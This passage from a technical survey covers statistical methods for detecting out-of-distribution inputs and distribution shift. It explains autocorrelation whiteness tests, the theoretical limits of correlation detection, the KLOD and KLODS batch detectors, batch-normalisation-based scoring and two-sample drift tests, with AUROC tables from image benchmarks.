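If the residuals are independent standard normals, each ρ̂ₗ is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With L lags, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with L degrees of freedom, which has a mean of L and a standard deviation of √(2L). A true autocorrelation of ρ adds about dρ² to the statistic, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of features, d. With twelve lags, the standard deviation is about 4.9, and an autocorrelation of 0.1 at one lag adds about 1 to the statistic when d is 100 and about 31 when d is 3,072.

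Each uninformative lag adds noise, so the choice of lags matters. When a 32-by-32 colour image is laid out row by row, the same colour channel of the pixel directly below comes 96 places later. Wang and colleagues use only multiples of 96, up to a maximum lag of 1,200, which leaves twelve lags that all compare pixels in the same column. If they had used all 1,200 lags, the standard deviation would have been about 49, large enough to hide a term of 31.

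The chi-squared approximation becomes less accurate at long lags, where fewer pairs contribute to each estimate. For white noise, the statistic over these twelve lags averages about 15 instead of 12. The Ljung–Box statistic, whose formula appears in *Inferring serial correlation with dynamic backgrounds* (2021), corrects for the number of pairs and has the same chi-squared limit. The correction matters less if an engineer sets the threshold using held-out ID images, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

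### What an autocorrelation test can and cannot find

Wang and colleagues construct an example that a typicality test on the residuals misses. The first two residuals are drawn uniformly from a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin, and that pair repeats to the end of the sequence. The squares of each pair add up to 2, so the sum of squares is d, the average for white noise, and the typicality score is zero. But each residual equals the one two places later, so the estimated autocorrelation at lag 2 is 1, and this lag alone contributes d to the Box–Pierce statistic. For a small colour image, d is 3,072, whereas white noise would contribute about 1 at this lag. No residual can exceed √2 in size, so the marginals are not normal and the example is not a pure dependence shift.

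Autocorrelation tests miss other patterns. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.3 at odd positions and −0.3 at even ones, the products cancel and the estimated autocorrelation is close to zero. A correlation between one pair of distant pixels has almost no effect on an average over thousands of pairs. The tests can also miss dependence that involves no correlation, such as large residuals clustering in one part of the image with random signs.

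A standard whiteness test also ignores the size of the residuals. *How consistent is my model with the data* (2017) simulated data from a model with the wrong variance, and the Ljung–Box test did not detect the error. A sum of squares has the opposite weakness, since it depends on size but not correlation. The usual autocorrelation divides by the variance of the sequence being tested, so doubling every residual changes nothing. The formula above instead takes the variance to be 1, so doubling every residual multiplies Q_BP by 16. A high score can then come from residuals that are too large, even if they are uncorrelated.

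### Results on standard image datasets

The table gives AUROCs from Wang and colleagues' experiments on single images. The two-sided likelihood measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the median for ID images, much like a typicality test. The compressor ratio divides the likelihood by that of a general image compressor. The linear model is a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the pixels.

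| Training data and OOD images | Network: two-sided likelihood | Network: compressor ratio | Network: white noise | Linear: likelihood | Linear: two-sided likelihood | Linear: white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faces | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Faces, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
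| Faces, SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet, SVHN | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

With the linear model, the white noise test had the highest AUROC on five of the six pairings. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it reached 0.95, while the likelihood under the same model had an AUROC of 0.02. A multivariate normal distribution therefore reproduces the reversed likelihoods of deep generative models, which makes it harder to attribute the reversal to neural networks.

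The results for the autoregressive networks are more mixed. The white noise test scored best on only two pairings, and the compressor ratio on three. With TinyImageNet as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, the white noise test scored 0.62 and the two-sided likelihood scored 0.93. The white noise test was more consistent than the compressor ratio, which fell below chance on one pairing, while the white noise test never did. In another experiment, with ten OOD datasets and a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the compressor ratio had the better average rank.

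### What the benchmarks measure

The linear model's success also suggests a problem with the datasets. A linear model of pixels does not represent faces or house numbers, yet simple correlations between its residuals separate most of these pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that detectors can do well on the usual benchmarks by picking up low-level differences in texture, and that a high AUROC need not mean a detector has detected a change in content.

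Resizing can itself introduce a low-level difference. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, cite results for a diffusion-based detector tested on CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces. Its AUROC was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. In the first case, the detector was probably responding to blur.

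Wang and colleagues built harder benchmarks to reduce such differences. In one, the ID images come from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from the non-overlapping classes of CIFAR-100, such as flowers and furniture. Both sets come from the same larger collection, so they share much of their processing. On this benchmark, the white noise test scored 0.58 with the autoregressive network and 0.60 with the linear model, barely better than the likelihood.

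The test did much better on the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder, after a linear model had whitened them. The AUROC was 0.84 for an autoencoder with 64 latent coordinates and 0.80 for one with 512, compared with 0.64 and 0.73 for the compressor ratio. Correlations between raw pixels cannot explain most of this, since the linear model alone reached only 0.60. The improvement is plausibly because the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly and leaves parts of their shapes in the errors.

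The other harder benchmarks use images from the image generator BigGAN. The OOD images show two kinds of object, such as buses and vending machines, and the generator blends the two classes to make the ID images. Across three such benchmarks and four models, the white noise test was the best method in four of twelve cases, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.76. On images of elephants and magpies, the compressor ratio reached 0.93 with the smaller autoencoder, while the white noise test reached 0.76. Wang and colleagues suggest that engineers may have to develop detectors for particular problems, using what they know about likely OOD inputs.

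Low-level differences still matter in some applications. A difference in texture between X-ray images from two hospitals can mislead a diagnostic model, so a detector that responds to it would be useful.

### How weak a correlation can a test detect?

Benchmarks cannot show whether a better test exists. In *Detection of correlations*, Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012) answer that question for a simple case where a test sees one vector of n normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Under P, the features are independent. Under Q, every pair within some subset of k features has correlation ρ > 0, and the rest remain independent. They add a test's false-alarm rate to its highest miss rate over all such subsets, and ask when this total can approach zero as n grows.

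Their analysis uses the fact that the correlated features behave as if each contained a share of one common quantity:

Xᵢ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) Uᵢ,

where U and all the Uᵢ are independent standard normals. If the tester knows which features are correlated, the square of their sum is a good score, as it was for the hundred correlated features. The sum has a variance of k under P and k + ρk(k − 1) under Q, so ρk has to be large.

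If the tester knows only that the correlated features form an unbroken block, the natural test computes the squared sum for every possible block and takes the largest. With many blocks to check, some have large sums by chance, which raises the correlation needed by a logarithmic factor. If the correlated features could be any subset, the tester can add up all n features, but the independent ones add noise. The correlated features add about ρk² to the sum's variance, which would otherwise be n, so this works only if ρk²/n is large.

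For small scattered subsets, the sum over all features is useless even at ρ = 1. Very strongly correlated features can still be detected because their values are nearly equal. The test converts each value to its percentile, sorts the percentiles into narrow bins, and flags the input if any bin contains too many. The table summarises the levels, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, with examples for n = 10,000.

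| What the tester knows | Score | Correlation needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features | Squared sum of those features | ρ well above 1/k | 0.001 for k = 1,000 |
| They form a block | Largest squared sum over blocks | ρ well above log(n/k)/k | 0.0023 for k = 1,000 |
| No structure, k² much larger than n | Squared sum of all features | ρ well above n/k² | 0.01 for k = 1,000 |
| No structure, k² much smaller than n | Fullest bin of percentiles | 1 − ρ well below (k²/n)² | 1 − ρ below 0.008 for k = 30 |

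No test can do much better than these levels. A tester who knows nothing about which thirty of 10,000 features are correlated therefore needs a correlation above 0.99 to find them.

The generalised likelihood ratio test, a standard statistical method, computes the likelihood ratio for every possible subset and takes the largest. It is close to optimal for blocks, but Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that for arbitrary subsets it stays unreliable when ρ is below 0.6 and k grows more slowly than n to the power 0.7. There are so many subsets that, even when the features are independent, some subsets always look correlated by chance, and these determine the maximum. In part of this range the plain squared sum is reliable, and it takes far less computation.

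All of this assumes positive correlations, because positive and negative correlations cancel in a sum, as they did for the hundred features. A tester who does not know the signs lacks information about the correlation structure, just as one who does not know the positions does.

In images, pixels typically correlate most strongly with their neighbours. *Detecting Markov Random Fields Hidden in White Noise* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and colleagues, 2015) studies patches in which each feature depends on its neighbours by the same rule. A patch of k features then provides evidence from only about k pairs of immediate neighbours, compared with about k²/2 pairs when all the features share one quantity. If each value in a block is ψ times the previous value plus noise, detecting a block of k values among n requires ψ² to be at least of the order of log(n/k)/k. For a block of 1,000 out of 10,000, this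 means a correlation of about 0.05, roughly twenty times the level needed for a shared quantity.

Their test does not require knowledge of the rule. For each candidate patch, it predicts every value from its neighbours by least squares and computes the ratio of explained to unexplained variation. It then takes the largest ratio over all patches. With N neighbours per feature, not knowing the rule adds about √(N log(n/k))/k to the squared correlation needed for detection. For 24 neighbours in the same example, this roughly doubles the weakest detectable correlation.

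Searching patch by patch can detect local correlation that the Box–Pierce statistic dilutes by averaging over the whole input. Suppose that vertical neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 within a patch of 225 values in a small colour image, and no correlation elsewhere. The autocorrelation over the full sequence is only about 0.04, which adds about 4 to the statistic, less than its standard deviation with twelve lags. If the statistic were computed on the patch alone, the same correlation would add about 56. However, the patch search needs a higher threshold to allow for chance patterns in every patch.

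### Whiteness tests on inverted noise

Flow-matching models, a recent type of generative model, provide another way to get a sequence that should be white noise. A flow-matching model is a normalising flow that turns noise into an image by moving it along a continuous path. Inversion follows this path backwards to turn an image into a noise vector. A perfect model would turn ID images into vectors of independent standard normals.

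Bomatter and colleagues test this noise one image at a time, using two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of a noise vector's coordinates with a standard normal. The other statistic is the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum divided by the spectrum's mean. The power spectrum gives the strength of each frequency in the vector. White noise gives a ratio of about 1, and correlated noise gives a higher one because some frequencies dominate. They convert each statistic to its percentile among ID images and use the higher percentile as the score. The table compares this score's AUROC with those of other scores from the same flow-matching models.

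| Training data and OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Whiteness and normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN, faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Faces, CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| Faces, SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The new score was the best or nearly the best on every pairing, although 0.671 for faces against CIFAR-10 is still weak. On CIFAR-10 images with nineteen kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and compression, it had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality. Its worst result was 0.60, on images with altered contrast, where typicality did better.

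The spectral statistic is closely related to the Box–Pierce statistic. Its square equals the sum of the squared autocorrelations at every lag, if we join the end of the sequence to its beginning. Bomatter and colleagues prefer it to the Ljung–Box test because it does not require choosing a maximum lag. However, using every lag also adds the noise from every lag. In a vector of 3,072 coordinates, an autocorrelation of 0.1 at one lag raises the squared statistic by about 0.04, which is less than its standard deviation of about 0.05 for white noise. The twelve-lag statistic would easily detect the same correlation if it included that lag.

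The Anderson–Darling statistic is meant to check the marginals, but it also responds to dependence. It is a weighted average of the squared gap between the empirical and reference cumulative distributions, and squaring the gap produces a term for every pair of coordinates. For a hundred standard normal features, the statistic averages 1 if they are independent and about 6 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. In a single input, the component that the correlated features share shifts all their values in the same direction, so together they no longer look like a sample from a standard normal.

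This makes it hard to tell how much of the detector's success comes from correlation. When Bomatter and colleagues ran the two statistics separately on the damaged images, the spectral one was better at detecting motion blur and the Anderson–Darling one at detecting changes in brightness. They did not report separate results for the pairs of datasets in the table.

They also prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the intended rate as the number of held-out ID images grows. Their bound on the rate is loose at realistic sample sizes. With 5,000 images and an intended rate of 5%, it allows a true rate of nearly 20%, at 95% confidence. The measured rates, however, were close to the intended ones.

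The main practical difficulty is that inversion leaves correlations in the noise of ID images too. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, generated images with several diffusion models and then inverted them with DDIM, a common method. For each model they averaged the twenty strongest correlations between pixels within small patches. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.039 for the original noise and 0.382 for the inverted noise, even though the model itself had generated the images. With a model that works in the latent space of an autoencoder, the average for the inverted noise was only 0.045.

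The problem is worst in smooth areas such as plain sky. The inverted noise of the CIFAR-10 model had a standard deviation of 0.34 in those areas and 0.46 elsewhere, when it should have been 1. Staniszewski and colleagues trace most of the error in smooth areas to the first tenth of the inversion steps, and report similar correlations for flow-matching models. The larger error in smooth areas fits the main failure Bomatter and colleagues describe, in which CIFAR-10 images with large constant backgrounds keep visible patches in their noise and get high OOD scores.

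A threshold calculated for ideal white noise would therefore flag far too many ID images, so engineers need to set it using inverted ID images. The published fixes for inversion errors may not help a detector. Staniszewski and colleagues replace the first inversion steps with added random noise, and *SSI-DM* (2026) adds a little noise before inverting photographs of bedrooms. Both methods make the inverted noise look more random, which is useful for editing images, but the added noise probably also hides some of the correlation that would distinguish OOD images.

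A local measure could help separate smooth backgrounds from other structure. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) slides a small window over the inverted noise, flags positions where neighbouring values are more alike than in random noise, and reports the share of positions flagged. The paper uses this share to evaluate inversion methods, with a separate threshold for each size of noise vector. For OOD detection, the thresholds would have to come from ID images with similar amounts of smooth background, because otherwise the measure would mostly detect smooth areas such as plain skies.

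## Testing groups of inputs and groups of latent coordinates

A test on a single input must assume that the same correlation recurs at many positions. A test on a batch of m inputs doesn't need this assumption, because the batch gives m products for every pair of features. If two features are independent, their estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√m, so 100 inputs are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 between two particular features.

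Pooling a batch in this way assumes that its inputs share a source. This assumption is natural when the question is about the group itself, as in Zhang and colleagues' examples of unusual clusters of galaxies and stealthy cyberattacks.

### Fitting a normal distribution to a batch

Zhang and colleagues call their batch detector KLOD. It encodes the inputs with a normalising flow, computes the mean vector μ̂ and the covariance matrix Σ̂ of the n latent coordinates, and measures how far the normal distribution with that mean and covariance is from the standard normal prior. The score is the KL divergence between the two:

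KLOD = ½ [−log det Σ̂ + tr Σ̂ + μ̂ᵀμ̂ − n].

The term μ̂ᵀμ̂ is the sum of the squared means and grows when the latents move away from the origin. The trace, tr Σ̂, is the sum of the variances and grows when the latents spread out. The determinant is the product of the variances along the principal directions of the batch, so −log det Σ̂ grows when the latents have too little variance in some direction. For a direction with variance v, the trace and the determinant together contribute ½(v − 1 − log v), which is zero only when v is 1.

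The trace and the mean term add up to the batch's average sum of squares, which the latent log-density already measures. Only the determinant depends on correlation. Suppose two latents each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Their average sum of squares is 2, the same as for independent latents, but the variance is 1.8 along one diagonal and 0.2 along the other. The determinant is therefore 0.36, and the score is −½ log 0.36, or 0.51 nats, which is the pair's total correlation.

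If the latents are not normally distributed, the formula gives a lower bound on their divergence from the prior. The divergence equals the negative entropy of the latents minus their average log-density under the prior. The average log-density depends only on the latents' means and variances, so it is the same for the fitted normal. The fitted normal has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same means and covariances, so its divergence is the smallest. A high score therefore implies a large divergence if the batch is big enough to estimate the means and covariances well.

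A low score does not imply a small divergence, because KLOD, like any test based on covariances, misses dependence that does not show up between pairs of variables, such as a parity constraint.

Zhang and colleagues tested 2,000 latent vectors from each dataset for normality. The test did not reject normality for any of the training distributions, or for most OOD datasets with less varied pixels than the training data. It did reject normality for several datasets with more varied pixels, such as celebrity faces when the model was trained on house numbers. With 2,000 vectors of 768 coordinates each, the test may have missed moderate departures from normality.

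The earlier argument that OOD latents must be far from the prior needs one more step, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Zhang and colleagues prove a looser form of the inequality for normal distributions. If the divergence from A to B is at most ε₁ and from B to C at most ε₂, both small, then the divergence from A to C is at most about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), in any number of dimensions. With both at 0.01 nats, the bound is about 0.08. Therefore, if the ID latents closely match the prior, the OOD latents cannot also be close to it. The argument is weaker when the model fits the ID data poorly.

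The main difficulty with KLOD is the size of the covariance matrix. A covariance matrix estimated from m vectors has at most m − 1 directions with nonzero variance. With 768 latents, the determinant is therefore zero for any batch of fewer than 769 images, which makes the score infinite.

Detection with variational autoencoders depended on batch size in a similar way. A model trained on SVHN, with 16 latent coordinates, detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.922 using batches of ten and 1.000 using batches of 25. A model trained on CIFAR-10, with 32 coordinates, detected ImageNet32 with an AUROC of 0.540 using batches of 25 and 0.940 using batches of 50. In both cases, the smaller batch had fewer images than the model had coordinates, so a finite score must have come from rounding errors or an adjustment to the formula. Zhang and colleagues say that the formula is then just a statistic.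 The typicality test, which sums many small terms, did better on the ImageNet32 pairing with batches of 25, where its AUROC was 0.998.

### Splitting the latents into groups

To work with smaller batches, Zhang and colleagues split each latent vector into k groups of equal length. The coordinates are independent under the prior, so the KL decomposition also works with groups in place of single coordinates:

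KL(Q‖P) = (dependence between groups) + Σᵢ KL(group i under Q ‖ standard normal).

Each term in the sum contains the dependence within one group of coordinates and the shifts in those coordinates' marginals. The improved detector, KLODS, estimates this sum and leaves out the dependence between groups.

The choice of groups determines which correlations the detector can find. Suppose four latents A, B, C and D are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8 between A and B and between C and D. Their total correlation is 1.02 nats. The sum includes all of it if A is grouped with B and C with D, but none of it if A is grouped with C and B with D.

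KLODS also treats the groups as repeated draws of one shorter vector and fits a single normal distribution to all of them. This multiplies the number of vectors, but correlations with opposite signs can cancel. If C and D had a correlation of −0.8 instead, the pooled correlation and the score would both be zero.

The Glow models in these experiments have 768 latent coordinates, arranged as 48 channels, each a 4×4 grid of positions. KLODS treats each channel as a vector, so one image gives 48 vectors of length 16, enough to estimate a 16×16 covariance matrix with a positive determinant. Treating each position as a vector would instead give 16 vectors of length 48 per image, and the 48×48 covariance matrix would be singular with fewer than four images.

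Zhang and colleagues justify their choice differently. Their correlation matrices suggested that more of the divergence lies between channels than between positions, which would favour the alternative. But in nearly every channel of OOD latents, each position correlates most strongly with its neighbours. The 48 vectors therefore have similar correlations, which pooling preserves. They found no such shared pattern in the correlations between channels. Both explanations are plausible, and singularity alone can explain the difference on single images.

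Even 48 vectors give a noisy estimate. If an image's latents are white noise, the 16-dimensional normal fitted to them still has an average divergence of about 1.8 nats from the prior. With five images, this falls to about 0.3 nats. Each batch size therefore needs its own threshold, preferably computed from held-out ID batches.

### Results with batches of five images

The table compares KLODS with the typicality test on the full likelihood, using Glow and batches of five. Where the table lists a contrast factor, Zhang and colleagues changed the contrast of the OOD images to bring their likelihoods close to those of ID images.

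| Training data | OOD images | KLODS | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 1.000 | 0.775 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, contrast × 0.12 | 0.970 | 0.316 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, contrast × 2 | 1.000 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.900 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32, contrast × 0.3 | 0.720 | 0.409 |
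| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.072 |

KLODS does far better than the typicality test when the likelihoods of ID and OOD images overlap. When they do not, the typicality test can be better, as with unaltered ImageNet32 images under the CIFAR-10 model.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison on celebrity faces may be unfair to the typicality test. Even after 2,000 passes through the training data, Glow gave training faces and held-out faces noticeably different likelihoods, so the average over training faces is a misleading centre for the test. A test centred on held-out faces would probably have scored well above 0.072.

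Typicality also does poorly when a batch mixes different kinds of OOD data. With the CIFAR-10 model, its AUROC was 0.986 for batches of house numbers and 1.000 for batches of faces. When the OOD batches contained both, its AUROC fell to 0.608 for batches of five and 0.528 for batches of ten. House numbers have unusually high likelihoods under this model and faces have unusually low ones, so they cancel in the average, and they do so more reliably in larger batches. KLODS had an AUROC of 0.982 on the mixed batches of five.

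These results do not show how much of the improvement comes from correlation, because the score also depends on means and variances. Zhang and colleagues report that OOD latents always had a larger mean term than ID latents. The best evidence on this question comes from images whose latents they had rescaled to length √768. Rescaling fixes the sum of the trace and mean terms, so the score can vary only through the determinant. KLODS performed as well as before, except that pairings with CIFAR-10 needed about five more images per batch. The detector therefore uses more than the overall size of the latents, although the determinant depends on unequal variances as well as correlation.

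### Single images and similar datasets

KLODS can also score a single image by using the image's 48 channel vectors as the sample. The table compares this single-image version with Zhang and colleagues' re-implementation of the compressor ratio and with the originally published compressor-ratio results, which used a modified Glow model.

| Training data | OOD images | KLODS | Compressor, re-implemented | Compressor, published |
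|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.852 | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.839 | 0.563 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.541 | 0.509 | 0.736 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.438 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, contrast × 0.12 | 0.725 | 0.753 | – |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.550 | – |
| Celebrity faces | SVHN | 0.947 | 0.839 | – |

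KLODS did better than the re-implemented method on most pairings, but of the four pairings with published results, it was ahead only on TinyImageNet. It was also much less reliable on single images than on batches. For faces against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.690 with one image, 0.863 with two and 0.985 with four.

Neither KLOD nor KLODS reliably separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with Glow. Both had an AUROC of about 0.70, even with batches of 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model, which does not generate recognisable CIFAR-10 images. Its ID latents are therefore too far from the prior for their theory to apply, and they argue it is meaningless to expect good detection from a failed generative model.

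This explanation is incomplete, because the same latents contain usable evidence. When Zhang and colleagues scored batches by the standard deviation of the correlations between latents, the AUROC passed 0.90 with 250 images. They also reached an AUROC of 0.98 with KLOD, using a variational autoencoder and 150 images, compared with 0.884 for typicality. Comparing each batch with a normal distribution fitted to ID latents, instead of with the prior, might also help when the model fits badly. The divergence between any two normals also has a simple formula, but estimating the ID covariance would need a large sample.

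### Using the rest of the batch to score each input

Treating the inputs in a batch as independent draws from P is right for ID data. But if a batch might come from either of two sources, its inputs are dependent until we know which source it came from. Seeing one house number makes it more likely that the next image is also a house number, just as a dog's height helps us predict its weight when we do not know its breed.

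*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* exploits this kind of dependence using batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean activation and divides by the channel's standard deviation. During training, the layer computes these statistics from the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed averages from the training data, so an input's result does not depend on the rest of the batch.

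The proposed detector switches the layers back to training mode. The statistics of an ID batch are close to the fixed averages, so the likelihoods barely change. The statistics of an OOD batch can be very different from those averages. A RealNVP flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the following results in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihoods.

| Images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
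|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

In evaluation mode, SVHN has the higher likelihood, as in earlier experiments with flows. In training mode, its likelihood collapses.

A two-feature example from the paper shows how this can happen. In the training data, the first feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the second is always 0. The flow's first latent is the first feature, and its second latent is the second feature plus a normalised copy of the first. The OOD inputs have a first feature spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. In evaluation mode, both of their latents are small, and their average log-likelihood is −1.92, higher than the −2.84 of the training data. In training mode, the normalisation layer scales the copy up to a variance of 1, and the average log-likelihood of the OOD inputs falls to −2.38.

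The OOD inputs still have a higher likelihood than the training data, so a threshold on the training-mode likelihood would not work in this example. The change between modes does distinguish them, since it is 0.46 for the OOD inputs and zero for the training data. The paper's test therefore measures a change. It places each test input in batches of 64 with other test inputs and some training inputs, and computes the input's average log-likelihood when test inputs make up 10% of the batch and again when they make up 90%. A large difference between the two averages indicates an OOD input.

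With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.07 for the plain likelihood to 1.00, and on ImageNet from 0.51 to 0.98. With an autoregressive model, it raised the AUROC on ImageNet less, from 0.51 to 0.89. The test gives each input its own score but needs a batch of inputs from the same source.

In training mode, each likelihood is a proper density for one input given the rest of the batch. The sum of the logarithms of these conditional densities is a pseudo-log-likelihood, which approximates the joint log-likelihood of a model in which the inputs are dependent. As in the chain rule, the sum can reflect dependence between inputs because its terms are conditional on other inputs.

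Batch normalisation normalises each channel separately, so it does not measure correlations between channels. It can still respond to correlations between pixels, because a channel combines many pixels. In the earlier example with a hundred weakly correlated features, a channel that added them up would have a variance of 1,090 instead of 100. Whether the method detects a particular correlation depends on which combinations the network has learned. The method also requires a model with batch normalisation layers, which Glow does not have.

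### Testing features separately or together

Engineers who monitor a deployed model often have a reference sample from the training data and a recent sample of inputs. They can use a two-sample test to check whether both came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared two ways of running such a test when each input has K features.

One option is to test each feature separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the two samples. With K tests, some p-values will be small by chance, so with the Bonferroni correction we report a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/K. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, regardless of how the features depend on one another. But if a shift leaves each feature's marginal distribution unchanged, the detection rate is also at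 most 5%, however many inputs are tested.

The other way is to test all the features together with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a measure of similarity that decreases smoothly as the distance between two inputs grows. The statistic is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. To get a p-value, we shuffle the inputs between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the original. With enough data, MMD can detect any difference between the joint distributions.

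Rabanser and colleagues applied both to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with simulated shifts, including added noise, rotations, adversarial changes and missing classes. They tested raw pixels and several shorter descriptions of each image. The table gives the share of shifts detected using pixels, the outputs of an untrained autoencoder's encoder, and a classifier's class probabilities.

| New inputs | Pixels: separate | Pixels: joint | Encoder: separate | Encoder: joint | Classifier: separate | Classifier: joint |
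|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Separate tests on the classifier's outputs were the best method overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction is strict. The joint test was better on the encoder's outputs. When the best version of each method was given 1,000 inputs, separate tests detected 83% of the adversarial shifts and the joint test detected 40%. For strong noise, the joint test detected 100% of the shifts and separate tests detected 87%.

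This result is weaker evidence against joint testing than it seems, because none of the simulated shifts was designed to preserve the marginals. Each class probability also depends on the whole image, so a change in how pixels vary together can change the marginals of the classifier's outputs. Testing the ten outputs separately can therefore detect shifts that testing thousands of pixels separately would miss.

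Testing each pixel separately can also find real shifts. The original training and test sets of MNIST differ, mainly in how people drew the digit 6. For the 6s, the smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing features separately should detect large changes in a few features more often than pooling them does, but small changes in many features less often. In a calculation with 100 independent features of variance 1 and 200 new inputs, one feature's mean moves by 0.3. Testing each mean separately with the Bonferroni correction detects this shift 78% of the time. KLOD misses it more than 90% of the time because it also has to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances, which adds noise. If every mean moves by 0.05 instead, the separate tests detect the shift only 24% of the time, while a test that adds up the squared means detects it 90% of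 the time.

The Bonferroni correction remains a common baseline. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses it because it is simple and conservative. The correction can be too conservative when features are correlated, because it adjusts for K separate tests even if they nearly repeat one another. *Approximation Theorems for High-Dimensional Canonical U-Statistics* (2026) takes the largest of 20 single-feature MMD statistics and sets its threshold using their estimated joint distribution. When one feature shifted slightly and the underlying correlation was 0.8, this raised the detection rate from 19% to 31%. At zero correlation there was little difference. Accounting for dependence makes the threshold less strict, but a maximum of single-feature statistics still can't detect a shift that changes only the dependence between features.

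In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They injected artificial drift into a synthetic target column and tested it together with ten other columns. In the strong setting, an approximate version of MMD flagged 80.4% of the drifted sections of the data and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. The separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flagged every section, including the unchanged ones.

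This failure came from columns that contained identifiers, not from missing a change in dependence. Because of how Pullu and colleagues drew the two samples, these columns always differed between them, and one such column is enough to make the smallest p-value tiny. MMD's success doesn't show that it detected a change in dependence, since the drift could also change the marginal of the target column. The lesson is to check each column for irrelevant differences before running separate tests.

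### Sample size and computing cost

Estimating a full covariance matrix accurately takes many more inputs than features. Even with ten times as many inputs as features, if the features are independent with variance 1, the estimated variances along the principal directions range from about 0.47 to 1.73. For the 768 latents of Glow, ten times as many inputs would be 7,680 images.

A detector can often work without an invertible covariance matrix. For example, a batch of only 20 inputs gives 4,950 estimated correlations between the hundred normal features. If the features are independent, the squares of these estimates add up to about 260, give or take 5. True correlations of 0.1 raise the total by about 40 on average, so the shift is easy to detect even though the estimated covariance matrix is singular. The sum of squares also works when the correlations differ in sign. A correlation of 0.1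 between a single pair would be far too weak to detect with 20 inputs, but the sum combines a little evidence from each of thousands of pairs.

Computing time limits MMD differently. The exact version compares every pair of inputs, so doubling the sample quadruples the work. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 new inputs for this reason, and Pullu and colleagues at 3,000 rows. Pullu and colleagues ran an approximate version on the full table, which replaces the similarity function with 200 random features and compares their averages. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and each section took a few seconds on a computing cluster.

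### Delay and dilution

A batch detector cannot respond until enough inputs have arrived. If it needs 250 images to tell CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, the classifier may label 249 unfamiliar images before the detector can respond. An engineer can apply the test to the most recent 250 inputs each time a new one arrives, but the first OOD inputs then share the window with many ID inputs. Overlapping windows also give dependent results, and Pullu and colleagues note that this makes the nominal false-alarm rate hard to interpret.

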